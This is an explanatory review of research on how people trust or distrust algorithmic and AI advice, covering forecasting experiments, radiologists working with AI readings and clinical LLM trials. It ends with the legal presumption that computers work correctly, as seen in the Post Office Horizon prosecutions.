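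People had high expectations of themselves as well as of the model, contrary to the perfect automation schema. In the larger airline study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed six. They expected to place 17 themselves, though people placed only about two.

Dietvorst has since offered another explanation, summarized by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. He argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some goal, when they should ask whether it would outperform them. In one study, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The MBA model failed the 5-percentile test on 82% of its forecasts, so it would look inadequate to anyone who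 judged it against such a goal. Human forecasters failed even more often, but people may never have asked whether their own forecasts were good enough.

"Aversion" may also not be the right word. Psychologist Tania Lombrozo pointed out in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015) that someone can prefer Thai food to Indian food without disliking Indian food. She suggested that people may think they have a better algorithm of their own because they have information that the model lacks, such as what sort of person chooses a particular degree. In that case, they would be misjudging their own accuracy more than the model's.

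### Whether an algorithm can learn from its mistakes

A mistake matters less if the person or model that made it is likely to improve. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether this belief reduces trust in algorithms.

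In one of their seven studies, 200 people read about either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality traits. Both descriptions said that 80% of the assessments had been correct and 20% incorrect. On a 7-point scale, people rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more, at 5.0 compared with 4.6. In a follow-up with 400 people, some descriptions showed accuracy rising from 60% in the first three months to 80% over the year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0, the same as trust in the psychologist, which did not change.

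In another study, 300 people chose between a psychologist's and an algorithm's assessment of a stranger, with a chance of a $1 bonus if they picked the accurate one. They learned nothing about the psychologist's record. When they also knew nothing about the algorithm's record, 26.7% chose the algorithm. The share rose to 50.5% when they learned that the algorithm was right 80% of the time, and to 66.3% when they learned that it had improved to 80%.

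The last increase, of about 16 points, supports the explanation. But the larger increase, of about 24 points, came from telling people that the algorithm was wrong one time in five, whereas in the MBA study, learning about a model's errors made people less willing to use it. Both results make sense if people compare an algorithm's error rate with the rate they had assumed. Dietvorst's participants expected the model to come close on nearly half of its forecasts and then saw it do so on less than a fifth. Reich's participants may have assumed that an unfamiliar algorithm for judging personality would be wrong more than 20% of the time, so the actual rate would have been lower than they expected. It may also matter that they read a summary instead of watching individual mistakes.

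Describing a program as able to learn can make people more willing to use it, even when they have no real evidence that it learns. In a study of 200 people who could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to a program, 43.6% chose the program when the researchers called it an "algorithm" and 66.7% when they called it a "machine learning algorithm", although the longer name gives no information about the program's accuracy.

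The belief that algorithms cannot learn is sometimes correct, since a fixed formula will keep making the same kind of error. But this is a poor reason to prefer a less accurate forecaster for the next ten forecasts, as Dietvorst's participants did. The belief probably explains part of why people trust a human more than an algorithm with an equal record, but it explains less well why they would choose a forecaster they had just seen do worse.

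### Preferring a riskier forecaster

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so a forecast that is 5 points off seems much worse than a perfect one, but one that is 35 points off seems barely worse than one that is 30 points off. They report nine studies with 4,820 participants in support of this.

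Such a preference can favour the less accurate forecaster. Suppose that dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error. A model that always misses by 16 points causes a dissatisfaction of 4. A person who misses by 1 point half the time and by 36 points the other half has a larger average error, 18.5 points, but causes an average dissatisfaction of 3.5, the mean of 1 and 6. Someone with this preference would choose the human forecaster even if they knew exactly how both performed.

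People prefer human forecasters to a model mainly where outcomes are hard to predict. If outcomes are predictable, a good model is already close to perfect, so a human's occasional near-perfect forecast is little better. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this implies that people may have nothing against algorithms as such, and may be accepting a higher risk of very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones.

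A taste for risk may explain why people reject algorithms in some uncertain areas, but it does not easily explain the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. Taking a risk can be sensible when a nearly right forecast is worth a great deal and one that is 20 points off is as useless as one that is 40 points off. The MBA study paid people on this basis, since any forecast more than 5 percentiles off earned nothing. But the model also produced more forecasts within 5 percentiles than people did. In the larger airline study, participants in every group rated the model as more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

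### Easy and blatant mistakes

People may judge a machine by the kind of mistake it makes, whereas the explanations so far treat all errors of the same size alike. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for detecting targets and varied which targets it got wrong. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less, and disagreed with it more often on difficult targets, than people whose aid erred only on difficult ones.

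It is reasonable to expect a person who fails at an easy task to fail at harder ones. A student who cannot add will probably not manage calculus. This inference works less well for machines, which can fail at something a person finds simple and still do well at something hard. It can also lead people to reject the more useful aid. If two aids have the same error rate, but one errs only on easy cases and the other only on hard ones, a person has a much better chance of overriding the first aid's mistakes, because people can catch mistakes on easy cases without help.

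*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognize. People avoided an algorithm after it made such mistakes, and giving them more expertise weakened the effect. This may be because people who know little about a task notice only the most obvious errors and judge the algorithm by those, while people who know more can also see what it gets right.

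Two of the experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model in a numerical estimation task, and the other used a large language model in a reasoning task. In both, blatant mistakes caused more aversion to the model. The second experiment extends the finding from simple statistical models to the kind of AI that many people now use, and it suggests that a language model's reputation may depend more on its most blatant errors than on its error rate. The remaining experiment directly replicated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion in that study too.

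The same two experiments also tested reactions to human advisers, and participants avoided a person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. This result challenges Dietvorst and colleagues' view that people tolerate errors from humans that they would not accept from machines. It matches the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, in which people forgave an AI as readily as a human. Both views could be partly right if a machine's mistakes more often look blatant. For example, a person who wrongly predicts that a promising applicant will do well has made an understandable mistake, while a formula that rates the same applicant poorly may look foolish if the applicant succeeds.

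### Algorithm appreciation and the weight of advice

In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of algorithm aversion. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included estimating a quantity from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs and whether people would be attracted to each other. Other researchers who were asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

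Experiments of this kind ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and let them revise. The weight of advice measures how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone predicts that a song will reach number 60 in the charts, sees an algorithm's prediction of 20, and revises theirs to 44. The weight of advice is (44 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.4, meaning they moved 40% of the way to the algorithm's prediction. If the same advice from a person would have moved them only to 50, its weight would be 0.25. Algorithm appreciation is the difference between these two weights.

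Giving advice more weight does not always improve a forecast. If the person's and the adviser's errors are unrelated and equally likely to be too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is s² / (s² + a²), where s is the person's typical error and a is the adviser's. This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate and 0.8 if the adviser's typical error is half as large as the person's. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a person's advice 0.25 favors the algorithm but may still use both kinds of advice too little.

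Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, asks how to reconcile the results of Logg and colleagues with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Differences in design explain much of the conflict. Logg's participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it. Logg and colleagues also let people combine the advice with their own estimate, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose one or the other for all ten forecasts. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm was weaker.

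Professionals who make forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did. They may have had more reason to trust their own judgement in general, but on these tasks doing so made them less accurate. This is worrying for workplaces, where the person deciding whether to override a model is often an expert.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. Experience of errors does not explain all of the differences, and the kind of decision seems to matter too. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a recommendation for an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In a 1998 study, by contrast, people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it supposedly came from an "expert system" than from a human, and this preference persisted after they saw the system make mistakes.

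### When each pattern appears

The largest attempt to explain the difference is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and do not think the decision needs to account for an individual's particular circumstances. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

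The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the results for each combination after removing eight outliers. Positive numbers mean a preference for AI and negative ones a preference for humans:

| | Personal treatment seen as unnecessary | Personal treatment seen as necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seen as more capable** | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seen as less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

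People therefore don't always prefer an AI that they believe makes fewer errors. When they want individual treatment, they favour humans even where they see AI as more capable. This may help explain why seeing the model err had a larger effect in the MBA studies than in the airline ones. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but they didn't think people had this advantage in the airline studies, where the task was to rank states.

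The two conditions leave much of the variation in results unexplained. Even in the one combination that favours AI, the predicted range for 80% of comparable samples is −0.14 to +0.67, so some would still show a preference for humans. Preference for AI was also stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, which is another reason not to infer reliance from trust.

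More importantly for Dietvorst's hypothesis, the factors tested in the meta-analysis do not include whether participants had seen the AI make mistakes. The meta-analysis shows which decisions people would rather leave to a human, but not how much seeing errors changes that preference. The studies it covers also date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots every day.

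*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found a small reluctance to accept AI in place of humans, which has decreased over time. The decrease could mean people's assumptions about AI errors are improving as AI does, but it could equally mean people are getting used to relying on AI whether or not it is accurate.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

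If people reject a model because they know it will sometimes be wrong, they might accept it if they could correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) with 288 people who predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Everyone first learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for 20 students, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy.

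When people could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely, 73% did. People who had either option made smaller errors on average and earned more than people who had neither.

A second study, with 816 online participants, varied how far people could adjust the model's forecasts. The model was chosen by 47% of people who could make no adjustment, and by 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. A change of 2 percentiles can do very little to correct a model that typically misses by 17.5, so people probably didn't choose the adjustable version in order to fix its errors. Having some control over the forecasts seems to have been enough to make more people choose the model.

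In the researchers' third study, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who could adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. Adjusting the model also made people think better of it relative to themselves, although those who could not adjust it had made no forecasts of their own to compare.

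In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust the forecasts as much as they liked averaged 20.3, and people who used only their own judgement averaged 24.5. Limiting adjustments therefore kept people from making the forecasts much worse. As a rough estimate, if these errors applied to the choices in the first study, offering limited adjustments would reduce the whole group's average error from about 22.5 to 19.5 percentiles, almost entirely because more people would use the model.

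Giving people wider control can cause problems, as it did in the early American space programme. Collins describes how the Mercury astronauts, whose flights were mostly automated, asked for and received manual control of the capsule's thrusters. On one flight, Scott Carpenter left the manual and automatic systems running together for ten minutes, ran out of fuel during re-entry and landed 250 miles off target.

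Tight limits on adjustments are a good idea only when the model is better than the person and has most of the relevant information. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. A sales manager who hears that a competitor's factory has burned down should be able to change the forecast by more than 2%. The participants were also students and online workers. Professional forecasters are more resistant to algorithmic advice, so they might be harder to persuade.

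Letting people adjust forecasts also makes them more willing to use forecasts from another person. In a further experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who used an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem reluctant to commit to any adviser they know to be imperfect, and this reluctance accounts for some of what looks like aversion to machines.

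Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a small average reduction, with an effect size of 0.23. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. They consider telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms among the most promising approaches.

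Like the words "machine learning" in Reich and colleagues' study, such measures give people no information about when the algorithm is wrong. They therefore help only where the algorithm clearly outperforms the people using it, as in the MBA and airline studies.

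## Radiologists working with AI readings

People in the forecasting experiments had little information that the model lacked, so they usually did best by leaving its forecasts alone. But radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, have years of training and often know a patient's symptoms and test results, which are not available to an AI that is given only the image. A radiologist may therefore have good reason to override an AI even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. In experiments, radiologists have relied on AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

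### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Wrong machine readings misled experts well before today's AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Alberdi and colleagues of older software for finding breast cancer. When the software missed a cancer, readers working without the software recognized the cancer 46% of the time, while those using it did so only 21% of the time.

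*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect in radiologists who believed they were using a new AI product, which did not exist. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI's suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, to establish its credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category and what those rates imply for the 40 mammograms together.

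| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong | Overall (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Radiologists who accepted every suggestion would have chosen the right category 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly, so the other two groups fell short of the break-even ratio.

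The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. The AI was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, so their rating of it looks too high. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably contributed to that rating. Still, a radiologist who believed both ratings had good reason to follow the AI.

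The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Bernstein and colleagues ran a small pilot study that included readings without AI. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays several times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time, and later saw AI results that the researchers had made up. On four X-rays that showed lung cancer but were labeled "normal", the radiologists failed to order a scan 2.7% of the time without AI and 21% to 33% of the time with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. On eight X-rays without cancer that were labeled "abnormal", they ordered a needless scan 51% of the time without AI and 81% to 86% of the time with it. The exact rates are rough with so few radiologists and cases, but the wrong labels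 clearly changed decisions that the same people had got right.

Studies disagree about whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by AI errors. RSNA, a radiology society, quotes Dratsch as surprised that even highly experienced readers were affected. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without the AI.

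This could be chance, since each rate comes from only 30 readings. Experts may also find it easier to reject a mark on a blood vessel, which they can inspect, than a suggested category, which doesn't point them to a specific place on the image.

### Giving AI predictions too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) reports a larger experiment that suggests the opposite. In it, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the round, they also saw an AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They then gave their own probabilities. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

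The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. In a closing survey, only 16% of the radiologists said the AI was inaccurate.

The average combines two opposite effects. AI predictions that almost ruled out a condition improved the radiologists' readings, while uncertain predictions made them worse. Someone who reasons well should not do worse, on average, for having more information, so Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were combining the AI's evidence with their own in the wrong way.

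### Combining two readings of one image

Their model works with odds. A 20% chance that a patient has a condition means odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by how many times as common that evidence is among patients with the condition as among those without it. Suppose a radiologist starts at 20%, and the AI gives a result that is three times as common among patients with the condition. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A less accurate AI would have a multiplier closer to 1, so it should change the radiologist's estimate less.

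The multiplier should also depend on how much the two readings rely on the same evidence. If the AI is responding to the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%, the radiologist has already counted most of that evidence. The right multiplier might then be only 1.2, which would raise the probability from 20% to 23%.

Agarwal and colleagues describe what radiologists actually do by giving each source a weight:

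log(final odds) = w × log(AI's multiplier) + v × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reader gives the AI's result and their own reading a weight of 1 each, and uses a multiplier for the AI's result that allows for the overlap between the two. The researchers call it automation neglect when the weight on the AI's result (w) is smaller than the weight on the radiologist's own reading (v), and automation bias when it is larger. A separate mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect, is to treat the two readings as independent and so use the multiplier that would be correct if the radiologist had not looked at the same image.

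In the version of the model that fits the data best, radiologists make both mistakes. They give the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88, and they ignore any overlap between the two. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would finish at about 28%. That is too low if the AI's evidence is new, when the correct answer is 43%, and too high if most of it overlaps, when the correct answer is 23%. A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards it on a particular scan.

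Distrust alone could not explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts in the right direction, and so does better than one who ignores it. But a radiologist who overlooks the overlap between the AI's information and their own can adjust in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50% because of a shadow on the X-ray. An AI reading the same X-ray estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats that as independent evidence will raise their own estimate, because 30% is well above 10%. But the AI has probably responded to the same shadow and given it less weight, so the radiologist's estimate should usually fall. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that ignoring this overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.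 In those cases, the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate.

The researchers did not preregister this analysis, and the weights are averages over radiologists who differed a good deal, 48% of whom did better with the AI. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in a separate experiment on AI recommendations.

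These results are partly compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Someone who gives an AI a quarter of the weight it deserves will still move towards its mistakes. But such a low weight does not easily explain why the inexperienced mammogram readers did so badly when the suggestion was wrong. They had seen ten correct suggestions in a row and received a finished category they could accept, while Agarwal's radiologists received a probability and had to produce their own. The studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

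### Disagreement in working hospitals

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, examined real decisions by 389 radiologists at a large academic health system, covering 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. Questioning the flags more often makes sense if they are wrong more often, as alarms for uncommon conditions tend to be.

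Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists had learned that the flags were usually right or had got used to deferring to them. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same. Follow-up scans do not show who was right either, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days, and a clot can clear before the scan.

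Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none. The researchers also recorded how often radiologists hovered over the AI's alerts on screen, as a sign of engagement. Those who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Agreement was 81% among those who hovered over 8% of alerts and also among those who hovered over 45%. The radiologists who hovered least may have been ignoring the AI's findings, while those who hovered most may have been checking them closely, so the same rejection rate can come from different behaviour.

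Radiologists' own reports suggest that they rely on AI too little. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain, in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*. About half trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 3% did when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than one in five thought its false alarm rate was acceptable, so alert fatigue may partly explain the low trust.

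If radiologists trust an AI only when it agrees with them, it cannot correct their mistakes, but it can still make them more confident. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiologists in training reread mammograms after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their BI-RADS category, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgement. The AI's agreement deserves less weight than they gave it if both readings depend on the same features of the image.

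### Planted errors and confidence ratings

Researchers have also planted errors in advice from language models, which doctors increasingly use for diagnosis. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some with serious planted errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Because the comparison group received good advice, the difference in scores reflects both the harm done by the errors and the missing benefit of correct suggestions.

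A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not tell a doctor which suggestions to reject. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of more specific guidance. Seventy-two physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings for each case probably accounted for most of the improvement, because the benchmark figure was the same for right and wrong advice, but the trial did not test the two separately.

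Dratsch, too, suggested showing users how confident the AI is, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. Agarwal's experiment is evidence that this may not help much. Its radiologists saw a probability for every condition, and the uncertain predictions were the ones that misled them.

The conflict may arise because the two kinds of display mean different things. A traffic light beside a recommendation shows the doctor how reliable the recommendation is. A 40% probability of disease is the AI's estimate for the patient, and a radiologist can easily take it as moderate evidence of disease when it mostly means that the estimate is uncertain. The traffic light also drew on three other models, so it gave doctors information that the original recommendation did not contain.

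### Fear of blame

A radiologist who thinks the AI is wrong may still follow it to avoid blame. In Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey, 32% of radiologists felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast radiologists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Such fear makes a mistaken override seem worse to radiologists than a mistake made in agreement with the AI, without necessarily changing how often they expect the AI to be wrong.

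Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether jurors would judge radiologists more harshly for overriding an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a patient's brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

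Some jurors also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information lowered the share siding with the patient from half to about a third. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". He says those who learn otherwise have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. No rule required the jurors to assume that AI is perfect, whereas some courts have applied legal presumptions to computers.

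The drop to a third has another possible explanation. If jurors thought the AI's error rate was low, they may have reasoned that a bleed that even the AI missed must have been very hard to see. The figure would then have helped the radiologist by making the AI look accurate.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found a smaller effect in a different kind of case. Their participants judged a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm after either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. US laypeople rated the reasonableness of the standard dose at 5.45 out of 7 when an AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended the unusual dose. They rated the unusual dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had recommended the standard dose. They rated both doses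 about 0.4 points lower when the doctor went against the AI.

The 248 German physicians in the study also thought rejecting an AI's advice was less reasonable when the advice matched standard care. Their opinion matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. But when the AI recommended the unusual dose, all groups judged accepting and rejecting the advice about equally reasonable, as US adults had in an earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021).

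Some direct evidence suggests that keeping a record of the AI's result changes what radiologists do. In Bernstein and colleagues' pilot study, radiologists ordered needless scans after a false "abnormal" label 86.0% of the time if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and 80.5% if they believed it would not. The corresponding rates for missed cancers were 33.0% and 26.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of seeing a wrong result, but the radiologists in the experiment could not be sued. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that this caution causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests.

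### Having the doctor read first

Radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's result have an independent judgement to compare with it. Jurors also seem to judge them less harshly when they miss something. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, even though they still missed the bleed.

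It is less clear that reading first improves diagnosis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. However, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

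That is to be expected if the AI is usually right, and its analysis alone scored 87%. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show which order protects better against wrong advice. The mammogram readers who received wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study might well have benefited from reading the images before seeing the suggestions.

Having the physician read first can also make the AI's answer less independent if the AI is given the physician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received the physician's answer, compared with 3% where it had not. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. Hospitals can avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the physician's view.

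Radiologists who make their own reading before seeing the AI's still have to combine the two, and they can count the same shadow twice, once from their own reading and again from the AI's. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without AI and then again with it, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected accuracy.

### Dividing the scans

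Agarwal and colleagues propose assigning most patients' X-rays to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than both. The AI's prediction would determine who reads each X-ray. The AI alone would read those where it is confident, and radiologists would read most of the others without seeing its prediction.

They calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI for one type of finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should handle almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take part in more cases, up to 51%, mostly without AI assistance. The most accurate division would produce fewer costly mistakes than radiologists working alone and save $4.90 of their time per patient. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases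 should go to a radiologist with AI.

This is a calculation from experimental data, made for one condition at a time. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

The Swedish trial MASAI tested a more cautious division of work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

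Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer (98.5%). It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is uncertain. The result still met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

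MASAI is strong evidence that an AI can decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test letting the AI read alone. The radiologists also had the AI's help in detecting cancers, which Agarwal and colleagues would mostly withhold. The trial introduced this help at the same time as it changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so it cannot show whether the help improved their readings or the gain came from sending the riskiest mammograms to two people.

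## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the presumption that computers work

The mock jurors who judged radiologists brought their own beliefs about how often an AI is wrong. Criminal courts in England and Wales instead presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A court therefore starts by assuming that the chance of error is close to zero, even for a system it knows nothing about. The rule is controversial because the Post Office used figures from faulty accounting software called Horizon to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches.

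### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone relying on a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact, including a prosecutor, to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the wording.

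As computer records became common, prosecutors found section 69 a burden. In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose" and proposed repealing it without a replacement. Courts would then apply an older presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the relevant time. The Commission took this presumption to cover computers.

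The Commission had sensible reasons for the presumption. Nobody disputes most computer records, so it saves the time and expense of proving the obvious. The Commission also saw the main danger. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing note on the computer-security blog Bentham's Gaze, quotes passages in which the Commission asked how defendants could produce evidence of a fault without knowing how the machine worked. The Commission answered that courts would demand very little from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more, and would not convict people merely for failing to produce evidence they had no way of getting. The vast majority of those it consulted agreed that this would work fairly.

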